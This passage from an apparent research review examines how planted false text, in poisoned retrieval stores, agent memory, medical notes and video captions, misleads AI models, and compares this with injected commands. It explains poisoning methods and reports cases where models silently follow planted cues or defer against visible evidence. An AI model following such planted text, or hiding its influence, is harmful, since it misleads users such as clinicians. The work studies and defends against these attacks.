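An attacker who can add one note to a patient's record could make a model miss a tumour by instructing it to describe the organ as healthy, as the injected text in Clusmann and colleagues' study did, or by falsely reporting that an earlier scan was clear. If the security view's boundary covers facts as well as commands, both notes exploit the same weakness, because the model gives the attacker's text authority it should not have. On the other three views, the false report is ordinary misleading evidence, and a model could believe it without being prone to following injected instructions.

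These positions predict different results for a model trained to ignore outside instructions. If the weaknesses are the same, the training should also help the model resist false statements from the same sources. If they are separate, the model could refuse every planted command and still repeat a planted falsehood. A result in between would mean that the weaknesses share some of their causes.

### How planted material reaches an answer

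Many systems search a document store before the model answers a question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An encoder converts every document into a vector in advance. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too, then copies the few documents with the closest vectors into the model's context. To poison the context, an attacker only has to edit something the system searches, such as a public wiki.

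Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied this in text-only systems and identified two conditions for success. The planted passage must match the question well enough for the system to retrieve it, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. The success rate is therefore roughly:

- attack success = r × g

Here r is the share of questions for which the system retrieves the planted material, and g is the share of those questions for which the model then gives the trap answer.

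A false passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the wrong answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would be easy to retrieve but would contain no answer, so Zou and colleagues built each passage from one part that resembles the question and another that states the falsehood in ordinary prose. For a question about who runs OpenAI, a language model wrote a story in which Tim Cook leaves Apple for the job. If a test model didn't give the wrong answer after reading the story alone, the researchers generated another.

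They added five such passages per question to a store of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the planted answer to 97 of 100 questions. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 97%. The system retrieved 96% of the planted passages, so the models usually had nothing else to read. Almost any reader who didn't already know the answer would be persuaded by five sources that agreed if no other source contradicted them. The result shows how easily an attacker can fill the context, but not how models respond when passages conflict.

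### Commands and false passages on the same questions

Zou and colleagues also made a comparison that bears directly on the dispute. For the same questions and the same wrong answers, they planted commands to give the answer instead of passages that stated it as fact. The false passages here lacked the added part that resembles the question. These are the results for PaLM 2 on three datasets:

| Dataset | Commands retrieved | Planted answer given | False passages retrieved | Planted answer given |
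|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73% | 62% | 48% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 75% | 71% | 36% | 57% |

An attacker doesn't need a command to control the answer. HotpotQA gives the fairest comparison because the system retrieved nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, and the false passages worked slightly better than the commands there. They also worked better on Natural Questions, even though the system retrieved fewer of them.

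The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers replaced false passages that failed on their test model but used one fixed wording for the commands. This probably made little difference on HotpotQA, where they needed only 1.24 attempts per passage on average. The rates also cover all 100 questions in each dataset, including those that PaLM 2 got wrong without an attack, so they are not trap-flip rates.

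More importantly, two separate weaknesses could both produce success rates near 100%. These commands also named the false answer, as did the one in Clusmann and colleagues' study. To learn whether the weaknesses have the same cause, researchers would have to reduce one and see whether the other changed.

### One false document among true ones

A planted document usually has to compete with accurate ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed the attacker only one passage per question. They rejected a plain command because existing defences can detect it. Their passage instead describes the correct answer as outdated and the wrong one as confirmed by recent data.

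Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested this attack, again using only text, on 921 questions for which the system could retrieve correct evidence. All four systems tested used GPT-5-mini. The standard system, which retrieved ten passages and answered once, had a trap-flip rate of 81.9%. The rate was 24.4% for a system using a recursive language model, which writes code to inspect a larger body of text piece by piece. Without the attack, both systems answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

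A model's susceptibility to false evidence therefore depends heavily on how the system presents and compares the documents. Debate between copies of the model was less successful. Korn gave ten copies one document each and had them argue, but this system failed to answer 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had planted anything. Differences between Korn's version and the original design may explain some of these failures.

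Korn also planted a simple contradiction that did not claim other sources were outdated. The attack that included this claim was stronger, and in three of the four systems, most of its advantage came from the effect of its wording after the system had retrieved the passage. That wording is hard to classify as either false evidence or an injected instruction. It contains no command, but a reader who believes it will disregard the other documents, which has the same effect as a command to ignore them.

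### Poisoned pictures and captions

Image stores require a different attack because the system may match the question against pictures instead of text. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied a system that stores pictures with captions. The system retrieves the pictures whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. In some versions, a multimodal model then checks whether each match is relevant. Another multimodal model answers from the pictures and captions that remain.

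The researchers' first attack plants false evidence about one question. If someone asks what colour dress a singer wore at an event, and the true answer is black, the attacker might choose white as the false answer. GPT-4 writes a caption describing a white dress, and an image generator makes a matching picture. In a stronger version, the attacker also slightly changes the picture's pixels to move its vector closer to the question's vector.

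LLaVA answered 59.2% of 125 MultimodalQA questions correctly before the attack. In the simplest system, which gave the model one picture and caption, accuracy fell to 41.6% under the basic attack and 11.2% under the stronger one. Under the basic attack, the system retrieved the planted picture and caption for 36.0% of the questions, and LLaVA gave the planted answer to 22.4%. Under the stronger attack, these figures rose to 88.8% and 56.8%.

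If we assume that LLaVA gave the planted answer only when it received the planted pair, dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives a g of 62% for the basic attack and 64% for the stronger one. Adjusting the pixels therefore made the false evidence much easier to retrieve but hardly more convincing.

On a second dataset, WebQA, the system gave the model two pairs. The stronger attack got its pair retrieved for 99.8% of the questions, but LLaVA gave the planted answer to only 23.0%. Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine pair beside the false one helped the model recover, but that can't be the main reason, because their figures imply that a genuine pair reached the model for at most about 22% of the questions. LLaVA also answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly before the attack.

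These attacks are a problem for the view that models rely more on text than on pictures. The picture and caption support the same falsehood, so a model that always relied on the picture would still give the wrong answer. A check for mismatches between pictures and captions detected none of the planted pairs.

The researchers' second attack aims to disrupt every question at once. It uses a picture whose vector is close to those of all the questions, with a caption that contains an instruction for the checking model to accept the picture as relevant. When the attacker had full access to the models, they also adjusted the picture's pixels to make the answering model more likely to reply "sorry", and accuracy on WebQA fell below 1%. This attack combines an injected instruction with adversarial noise, while the first relies on false evidence. Context poisoning is therefore a way of delivering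 misleading material, and its success alone is not enough to explain why the model's answer changed.

### Poisoned memory

An assistant's saved memory works like a document store that the system itself adds to. If the assistant saves a false statement from a web page, it can return in later conversations, perhaps without a record of its source. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on the long-term memories and document stores of AI agents. The attack achieved high success rates with few poisoned entries and left the agents' ordinary behaviour intact.

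*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares poisoned memory with advertising and propaganda, which leave people with memories that influence later choices. Something similar happens in hospitals without any attacker. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. The latest note contains no command for a model to refuse, and a trusted member of staff wrote it.

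### False evidence in chest X-rays

The closest comparison with the injected commands in Clusmann and colleagues' study is *MC-CXR*, the multimodal benchmark of 240 chest X-rays. A radiologist rewrote three kinds of text to imply a wrong finding: the reason for the scan, the report on an earlier scan, and a preliminary note on the current one. None of the rewritten text contains a command to the model.

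These are the average flip rates over ten models for the truthful and misleading versions of each kind of context:

| Added material | Truthful version | Misleading version | Difference | Share of misleading flips to the trap answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 64.8 points | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 32.8 points | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 14.3 points | 64.2% |
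| Arrow on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 19.3 points | 16.5% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 6.5 points | 18.0% |

The preliminary note had by far the largest effect, and most of that effect came from its content. An earlier X-ray mostly just disrupted the answers, as it had for Claude Opus 4.7. (The two arrow conditions use partly different cases, which makes that difference less exact.)

The truthful rates measure more than instability. The truthful note comes from the report on the current image, so it supplies the answer, whereas a real earlier report may describe a condition that has since changed, and the reason for a scan may suggest several findings. Notes may also be more persuasive because they sound more authoritative, but Lee and colleagues did not vary the notes' tone separately from their content.

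They also tested whether a rule about sources would help GPT-5.5, using 73 cases that it had answered correctly from the image alone. Telling it that the image was the primary evidence had no clear effect, but telling it to prefer the image when the context disagreed reduced the flip rate from 76.7% to 41.1% with misleading notes, and from 54.8% to 37.0% with earlier reports. This gives the security view some support, since a rule about which source to believe can protect against false evidence as well as commands. But the protection was only partial, and the researchers did not check whether the model still benefited from truthful notes.

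### False evidence in written medical questions

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested false medical claims on a much larger scale, using only text. The benchmark has 10,932 multiple-choice questions. In the main test, each question comes with one false sentence that supports a particular wrong option, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule. Eleven model configurations averaged 71.1% correct without the sentence and 38.0% with it. The flip rate was 51.5% and the trap-flip rate was 45.4%, so nearly nine in ten flips went to the option the sentence supported.

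The claimed source made a large difference. Sentences attributed to a patient flipped 18.5% of right answers, compared with 69.5% for those attributed to an authority such as a clinical guideline. But sentences with no named source flipped 65.2%, so an attacker would gain little by forging a guideline instead of leaving out the source.

The type of claim also mattered. Invented exceptions flipped 64.1% of right answers and false numerical thresholds flipped 60.9%, while irrelevant details presented as important flipped 20.9%. The more effective claims change the rule for choosing an answer without instructing the model to choose a particular one.

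In a second test, the researchers gave models a false sentence for every wrong option and a true one for the correct option. The flip rate fell to 18.7%, even though the context contained more falsehoods. Models seem able to use true evidence to resist false evidence when they have both, much as they did in Korn's more resistant system. A planted document is therefore most dangerous when it is the only source on the point.

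Some of the flips may have been reasonable, because a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers judged that the official answer remained correct after the addition in only 84.3% of 89 sampled cases. In a separate review of 89 answers, the panel classed 34 as wrong, influenced by the false claim and potentially seriously harmful. Wrong answers made up 84% of the reviewed answers, compared with 62% in the main test, so this count can't be used to estimate how often such answers occur.

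### A bare answer and invented evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of false context on 8,627 questions from the same benchmark, again without images. An evidence cue is an invented medical claim that supports a wrong option, while an answer cue only asserts that the option is correct. For a given question, both cues support the same option and are attributed to the same source, so the comparison is much closer than one between different benchmarks.

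Neither cue contains a command, but the answer cue resembles one more closely because it gives the model nothing medical to evaluate. It is like the explicit hints in Dang and colleagues' experiments. These are the shares of answers that matched each false cue, and the shares of visible replies that did not mention it:

| Model | Followed evidence | Followed bare answer | Reply omits evidence | Reply omits bare answer |
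|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The first two columns cover all 8,627 questions, including those that a model got wrong without any cue. The last two cover a subset of 1,153 questions, for which a language model judged whether each reply mentioned the cue. A person who checked 100 cases agreed closely with the judge.

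All three models followed the bare answer more often than the invented evidence and mentioned it less often. Between 61% and 88% of the replies that didn't mention the bare answer had still followed it, whereas only 2% to 15% of those that didn't mention the invented evidence had followed that evidence. A doctor who reads only the reply would therefore often miss the influence of a bare answer.

Reasoning traces, the working that some models write before replying, were more revealing. The two open models mentioned the false cue in 81% to 98% of their traces, depending on the model and cue. GPT-5.4's full trace is not available to users. A second model, which did not know what the cue was, tried to detect influenced answers while raising false alarms on 5% of normal ones. It caught 46% from gpt-oss-120b's traces, or 78% with a description of typical signs of influence. The best result from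 replies alone was 32%. (The researchers developed the description from the same data, so the results with it may be too favourable.)

They also looked at when the cues took effect, using 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model followed a cue without mentioning it. They cut each trace at several points, added the first part to the question with the cue removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the completions still favoured the wrong option, the cue must already have influenced the partial reasoning. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through the trace when the cue was invented evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare answer.

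This suggests that invented evidence shapes the reasoning, while a bare answer has more effect on the conclusion. The result comes from one fairly small model, and there were no traces from uninfluenced answers to show whether models normally commit to an answer late. But if the difference is real, susceptibility to false evidence involves more than one weakness, and a bare answer could have more in common with a command than with an invented medical finding.

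An authority's assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than it did without a cue, whereas a patient's assertion added only 4 points. Simple obedience doesn't explain the effect of the answer cue either, because a model that obeyed any text in its prompt would have followed both assertions. GPT-5.4's answers seem to depend on whether the claimed source is likely to know the answer, although the model can't verify that the source is real.

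### Whether resistance to commands carries over

Training can make models much better at ignoring planted commands. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to reason about individual instructions in its input. In one set of tests with three kinds of indirect injection, the method raised resistance from 6.8–25.5% to 95.3–98.2%. If commands and false statements exploit the same weakness, the trained model should also repeat fewer planted falsehoods.

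Some of this training may not transfer. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) finds that models often learn the surface features of attacks instead of their purpose. The rejection rate for harmless tasks placed late in a prompt rose from below 10% to as high as 90%. A single word common in attack data could increase false refusals by up to 50%. A false finding in ordinary clinical prose would have none of these features.

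Many external defences have a similar limitation. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that current defences assume an attack will arrive as an instruction. One of them, DataSentinel, adds an instruction and raises an alarm if other text overrides it, so a false statement that gives no command would not trigger the alarm. Another method, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. *PARSE* (2026) notes that this does not help when the planted content looks like the rest of the document.

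Schlichtkrull explains why false statements need a different kind of check from injected instructions. A ticket seller's web page could command an AI agent to ignore cheaper competitors, or it could promise a refund that the seller doesn't intend to pay. The command looks suspicious on its face, but the agent needs evidence from elsewhere to judge the promise, which would be useful information if it were true. He writes that "Persuadability is a feature, not a bug", which is close to the view that models misapply a useful habit.

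One study gave 19 language models 60 misleading documents and asked whether to include each one in a summary for a user. The models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of them. But the test had no truthful documents for comparison, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. It also had no injected instructions, so it doesn't show whether the same models would have resisted them.

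False claims don't always change a model's answer. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which comments falsely claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Those models could inspect the code themselves, which may have given them better evidence than the comments. A model asked for a fact it doesn't know has no such evidence to check a false claim against.

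None of this proves that the two weaknesses are separate. A detector can be narrow even if the model's two errors have the same cause, just as a filter for English commands would miss the same commands in French. Training a model to track who wrote each passage might protect it against both commands and false statements, while training it to recognise typical attack phrases would not.

One indirect test for a common cause is whether models that follow more injected commands also accept more falsehoods. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, found that commands hidden in web pages succeeded 27.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 57.4% against Llama-3.3-70B. Schlichtkrull tested the same two models, which passed on the falsehoods in 78.3% and 93.3% of his misleading documents. The larger model did worse on both tests, which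 fits a common cause, but two models are far too few to establish a pattern, especially on different tasks. The larger model might also be better at finding and using whatever is in its context.

Ghadamyari and Habibi also built a filter that screens retrieved passages for both threats. It checks whether a passage instructs an AI and, separately, whether it is filler or written to mislead. They tested the filter on commands and on misleading pages, but used different questions and documents for each, so their results can't show how resistance to one relates to resistance to the other.

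Like OWASP, *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) uses "prompt injection" for misleading text as well as explicit commands. A single success rate covering both might therefore improve only because models have become better at resisting commands.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would start with two copies of one multimodal model and train only one of them to ignore outside instructions. The training examples should contain commands but no false factual claims, since otherwise the training would teach resistance to both. Researchers would then give both copies the same questions about the same images, with one of these additions:

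- a command to give a particular wrong answer
- a false statement that supports the same wrong answer
- a true statement that supports the correct answer
- a neutral statement of similar length
- a command unrelated to the answer, such as one to end the reply with a certain word

Every addition should be attributed to the same source and placed in the same position. Each should appear once as typed text and once in the image, because the two formats can have different effects. The unrelated command would test whether the model obeys instructions without giving it information about the question. If the trained copy ignored that command but still gave the wrong answer when another command named that answer, it might be treating the second command as evidence.

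Let C₀ and C₁ be the trap-flip rates with the wrong-answer command before and after training, and F₀ and F₁ the rates with the false statement. Then:

- transfer = (F₀ − F₁) / (C₀ − C₁)

Suppose training reduced the rate for commands from 60% to 5%. If the rate for false statements fell from 50% to 45%, the transfer would be 5/55, or 0.09, and most of that weakness would remain. If the rate for false statements fell to 10% instead, the transfer would be 40/55, or 0.73, which would be strong evidence for a common cause.

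Testing the trained copy on true statements would show whether it had started to ignore all outside text. High transfer would support the extended security view only if the copy still used true statements about as well as it did before training.

Researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, by training a copy of the model on true and false statements and testing it on commands. If training on commands helped the model resist falsehoods, but training on statements did not help it resist commands, then obeying injected commands might involve the general weakness plus something else, such as a trained habit of doing what the prompt asks. The experiment would need several models and training methods, because a method that only taught a model what attacks look like could hide a connection between the two kinds of resistance.

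## Do stronger models and longer reasoning resist false text in video?

Special training against false statements would matter less if general improvements in AI already made models harder to mislead. A more capable model interprets a video more accurately, so it has better evidence against a false caption, and a model that reasons at length can compare the caption with the frames before it answers. Better judgement should help if models are misapplying a useful habit of trusting text, but seeing the video more clearly may not help much if they trust text simply because it is text. Results from two 2026 video benchmarks seem to support different explanations.

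### Which changes to a video do the damage

The *INFACT* benchmark of Yang and colleagues has 9,800 questions, each with its own video. Some are about what the video shows, such as how many times a hammer hits the floor. Others, such as which city appears or whether the steps of a repair are in a logical order, also require knowledge of the world. The researchers tested 14 models on the original videos, then altered the videos and asked the same questions again.

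These are the resist rates, averaged over the 14 models:

| Change to the video | Questions about what the video shows | Questions that need world knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Added captions | 70.3% | 62.8% |
| Adversarial noise | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Garbled subtitles | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Compression, random noise and blur (average) | 80.3% | 83.3% |

The captions did the most damage. On the world-knowledge questions, every model kept fewer of its right answers with captions than with adversarial noise. Tarsier-34B kept 90.9% with the noise and 62.5% with the captions. On questions about the video itself, captions were worse than noise for 11 of the 14 models. One of the three exceptions, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a special case because the researchers computed the noise with its own encoder.

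Garbled subtitles did little harm, and every model kept at least 88% of its right answers with them. These subtitles contain errors but come from the real transcript.

Yang and colleagues conclude that corrupted evidence (captions, garbled subtitles and adversarial noise) hurts models more than a degraded picture does. On the world-knowledge questions this holds for 13 models, and Gemini 3 Flash ties. On questions about the video, the degraded picture hurt eight of the 14 models more, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Most of these exceptions arise because the average for corrupted evidence includes the nearly harmless subtitles. Without the subtitles, corrupted evidence is worse for 13 of the 14 models on these questions too. (The compression figures are identical for both kinds of question in all 14 models, so at least one set is probably not a separate measurement.)

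The caption result is harder to interpret because only a fifth of the added captions were false statements supporting a wrong answer. The rest were irrelevant sentences, and the published resist rates combine the two. The 12 open models lost about 40% of their right answers to world-knowledge questions when captions were present. If each video had only one kind of caption, the false ones could explain at most half of that loss. Unclear questions explain very little of it, since the human check of the labels implies a realistic maximum resist rate of about 98% for this mix of captions.

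In another test, the researchers shuffled or reversed the frames for questions that depend on the order of events, so that the video no longer supported the original answer. A model that had relied on the order should then change its answer. On the world-knowledge questions, which ask whether a procedure's steps are in the right order, eight of the 14 models never changed their answers, while Gemini 3 Flash changed 72% of its answers. A model that gave the same reply to every video would also change 0%. Even a perfect model might not reach 100%, because some of the original videos already had their steps out of order, so "incorrect" was still the right reply after shuffling. When a model ignores the order of events, its right answers to these questions don't come from the evidence that a false caption contradicts.

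### One changed fact on screen

*VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a false statement more cleanly by using three versions of each video, with no claim on screen, an accurate claim or a misleading claim. The two claims have the same lettering, position and timing, and differ only in a single fact, such as whether a boy pulls a girl or the girl pulls the boy. The benchmark has 5,063 such cases from 2,811 videos.

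Each question asks about the recorded scene, and the researchers rewrote or removed questions that the on-screen claim could legitimately answer. For instance, "What is the price?" might refer to the caption, but "the price on the shelf tag" refers to the scene. The researchers also made sure no claim covered the evidence. They did not tell the models to ignore on-screen text.

Without a claim, the 11 models answered 90.1% of the questions correctly on average. An accurate claim raised this to 98.5%, while a misleading one lowered it to 51.9%. Of the answers that were right without a claim, 42.8% changed to the trap answer when the models saw the misleading claim, and 0.6% changed to another wrong answer.

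Those last two figures show that the misleading claim leads models to the trap answer and doesn't just confuse them. The questions have three or four options, so if a claim only made a model less reliable, between a third and a half of its new errors would land on the trap by chance. The actual share was at least 96.6% for every model. The accurate claims also rule out extra text alone as the cause, because they look the same as the misleading ones but moved fewer than 1.1% of right answers to the trap for every type of fact.

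These results also fit the view that following on-screen text usually helps. Correct claims raised accuracy by 8.4 points, and misleading claims lowered it by 38.2. If all errors are equally serious, on-screen claims would help models overall on these questions as long as fewer than about 18% of the claims were false.

The effect varied greatly with the type of fact that the claim changed. These are the average trap-flip rates for nine of the 14 types:

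| Fact changed by the claim | Trap-flip rate |
|---|---|
| Whether an event happened, or how it ended | 72.1% |
| A comparison, such as equal or unequal amounts | 64.6% |
| The cause of something | 57.5% |
| A count, or who belongs to a group | 55.2% |
| The type of action, such as walking or running | 46.7% |
| The identity of an object, person or place | 29.2% |
| A number on a display | 21.7% |
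| Printed text or a logo | 21.0% |
| The subject of the whole video | 7.7% |

Zhu, Xu and colleagues suggest that models are easier to mislead when a question requires more than reading something off the screen. That explains the highest rates in the table but not the lowest, since a model can't simply read the subject of a whole video. Questions about order and duration also had a fairly low rate, 26.2%. The amount of evidence may also matter. Nearly every frame of a cooking video shows that it is about cooking, whereas an event may appear in only a few frames, some of which the model may never receive.

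### Does accuracy predict resistance?

*VisualTrust* gives little sign that it does. These are the results for nine of its models:

| Model | Accuracy, no claim | Accuracy, misleading claim | Trap-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.1% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.5% | 51.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 91.3% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92.8% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.1% | 50.9% | 45.6% |
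| Gemma-4-26B | 78.6% | 38.2% | 52.7% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4% | 49.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.9% | 70.9% | 23.4% |

The largest Qwen3.5 model has 44 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their trap-flip rates differ by less than two points. The larger models use only some of their parameters for each token, about 17 billion in the 397-billion version, so the difference in computation is much smaller than 44-fold. Seed 2.1 Pro was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the unaltered videos but changed to the trap answer far more often.

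Yang and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on unaltered videos also tended to be more reliable. Across their 14 models, the correlation between that accuracy and a combined reliability score was 0.978, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This result fits poorly with their abstract, which says that higher accuracy does not reliably carry over to reliability. They correctly point out that models with similar accuracy can still differ in how well they resist particular changes, but the overall relationship is very strong.

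The combined score might seem to explain the disagreement. For each kind of question, it is an average of three figures:

- reliability score = (resist rate under corrupted evidence + resist rate under a degraded picture + rate of changed answers after reordering) / 3

Noticing that frames are out of order is part of understanding video, so we would expect it to rise with accuracy. It also varied much more than the other two parts, from 0% to 72% on the world-knowledge questions, so it strongly influenced the ranking. But the correlation is still about 0.97 if we calculate it from only the published resist rates with added captions.

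The range of accuracy among the models matters more. Average accuracy runs from 42% to 77% in *INFACT*, while nine of the 11 models in *VisualTrust* score between 89% and 93.4%. A correlation that is obvious across a wide range can disappear when the models are this close together. The two closed models in *INFACT*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also far ahead of the rest in both accuracy and resistance to captions. Without them, the correlation between the two measures falls to about 0.84. In *VisualTrust*, the correlation between accuracy and resistance to the trap is only about 0.3.

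Lucky guesses probably strengthen the correlation between accuracy and resist rate in *INFACT*. Suppose every question had four options and a model guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer. A model with 43% accuracy would work out only 24% of the answers, so 44% of its right answers would be lucky. If a caption made it guess again on those questions, it would get three quarters of them wrong, and its resist rate would be 67% even if captions never misled it. By the same calculation, a model with 77% accuracy would have a resist rate of 93%. These figures are close to the actual ones, but they overstate the effect because models don't guess again after every change. Even the weakest models kept about 90% of their right answers when the subtitles were garbled.

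We also can't easily identify the guesses by asking the models how sure they are. Yang and colleagues collected 888 wrong answers from eight open models, and in 90% of them the model reported a confidence of at least 70%.

The two benchmarks agree more closely when the comparison is between different sizes within one model family. In both, size within a family has a small or inconsistent effect, and the large differences are mostly between families. On *INFACT*'s questions about the video, the resist rate with captions rose from 65.9% to 72.4% between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 32-billion-parameter version, but only from 71.5% to 71.8% between Qwen3-VL-8B and its 32-billion-parameter version. In the PLLaVA family, the larger model did worse.

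Neither study shows why the Gemini models are more resistant. Their training is secret, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues prepared the videos for each model as its developer recommends, so part of the difference could come from which frames each model received. Not all closed commercial models are more resistant, since Seed 2.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus did no better than the open models.

### Two more tests of size

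Size helped more in VisualTextTrap, a benchmark from Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*. It has 6,057 samples from three existing video datasets, with text that contradicts the scene, text that agrees with it or no added text. The researchers put the text on every frame. These are the shares of right answers with contradictory text:

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
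|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |

The questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25%. On TemporalBench, the two smaller Qwen models scored well below that, which again suggests that the false text led them to a wrong answer. The 235-billion-parameter version did much better than the smaller ones on all three datasets, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher still. The figures include questions that a model would have got wrong without any added text, so some of the larger models' advantage may come from better accuracy in general rather than resistance to false text.

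*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) puts the false claim in the user's message instead of the video. The user claims to be a video expert, describes something that didn't happen and asks whether the description is true. People rejected 89.6% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, but the other ten models each rejected fewer than half. Among the Qwen2.5-VL models, the rejection rate rose from 29.9% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 72 billion, and the newer Qwen3-VL-235B reached 41.0%.

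The same study compared two Qwen2-VL models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. After tuning, the share of false claims the models rejected fell from 37.8% to 29.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 32.4% to 25.7% for the 2-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more deferential as well as more useful.

However, the study has no matching set of true claims. A model that replied "true" to everything would score zero, so a general habit of agreeing could produce the same low scores, as Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge. *VisualTrust* doesn't have this problem because the model has to choose between facts and never has to endorse a claim.

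Larger size therefore gives some protection in some tests, but much less than whatever makes the Gemini models resistant. The text-only test with false physics formulas gave a similar result, since larger Qwen3 models learned rules better but did not get better at judging whether a rule applied.

### What models write before a wrong answer

All the models in *VisualTrust* reasoned before answering, with the closed ones set to their highest available reasoning effort. Reasoning was not enough to prevent the errors, but we can't tell whether it reduced them, because there was no matching run in which the models answered without reasoning first.

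Qi and colleagues prompted one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to work through the video step by step. Its accuracy with contradictory text rose from 27.8% to 29.5% on LLaVA-Video, and by about half a point on each of the other two datasets. A model trained to reason at length might benefit more than one that is only prompted to.

To see how such models handle a false claim, Zhu, Xu and colleagues examined 600 reasoning traces, 200 each from Gemini 3.5 Flash, Seed 2.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus. In half of each model's traces, the misleading claim had switched the model from the correct answer to the trap answer. In the other half, the answer had stayed correct. GPT-5.5 labelled the traces and was not told which group each came from.

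Depending on the model, 75% to 100% of the flipped traces cited the on-screen claim as a reason for the answer, compared with only 4% or 5% of the other traces. Of the 300 flipped traces, 138 also mentioned evidence against the claim, and 119 of those (86%) gave a reason to dismiss it.

The models' explanations often reconcile the video with the false caption in ingenious ways. In one video, a phone alarm shows 07:05 but the caption gives 07:04. Qwen3.5-Plus's explanation was that the alarm must have started at 07:04 and was still ringing a minute later. Seed 2.1 Pro first described an object on a bicycle as looking like a support wheel, then reclassified it as a pedal after reading a caption that said there were no support wheels.

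In a third example, Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked about a word on a revolving door. It wrote "I clearly see 'Sandhill' on the glass", but answered with the caption's word, "Welcome", reasoning that such questions usually come from a video's transcript. The model seems to have read the door correctly and deferred to the answer it inferred the questioner wanted, so this error may not reflect a mistaken belief.

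The figure of 86% is easy to misread, because it covers only traces that ended in the wrong answer. Many of the traces that ended in the right answer had noticed the conflict too and rejected the claim. We can estimate how often a model fails after noticing a conflict by weighting the two groups by its trap-flip rate, f:

- share flipped after noticing = (f × n_f) / [f × n_f + (1 − f) × n_s]

Here n_f is the share of flipped traces that noticed the conflict, and n_s is the share of still-correct traces that rejected the claim, which we can treat as having noticed the conflict. For Qwen3.5-Plus, f is 0.475, n_f is 0.61 and n_s is 0.86, so about 39% of the traces that noticed the conflict flipped, compared with about 72% of those that did not notice it. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures are about 13% and 51%.

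These are rough estimates from 200 traces per model. Models that detect a conflict usually resolve it correctly, and those that fail often never mention one. Detecting the conflict may not be why they succeed, though, since conflicts that are easy to detect may also be easy to resolve.

The traces are also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Seed 2.1 Pro returned only a summary of its reasoning, and a claim can influence an answer without appearing in the trace. The conflicts explained away in the traces nevertheless led Zhu, Xu and colleagues to build DEAR, an agent that looks for conflicting evidence separately from answering the question.

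### False statements inside the reasoning

A model can also make a false statement itself, early in its reasoning, and then build on it. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correct such errors by checking the video. They selected 100 short videos for which the reasoning and the answer were right. They changed one object, attribute or relation in the first, second or third step of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there. From several false replacements, they used the one to which the tested model assigned the highest probability, so that the error would be a natural one for that model.

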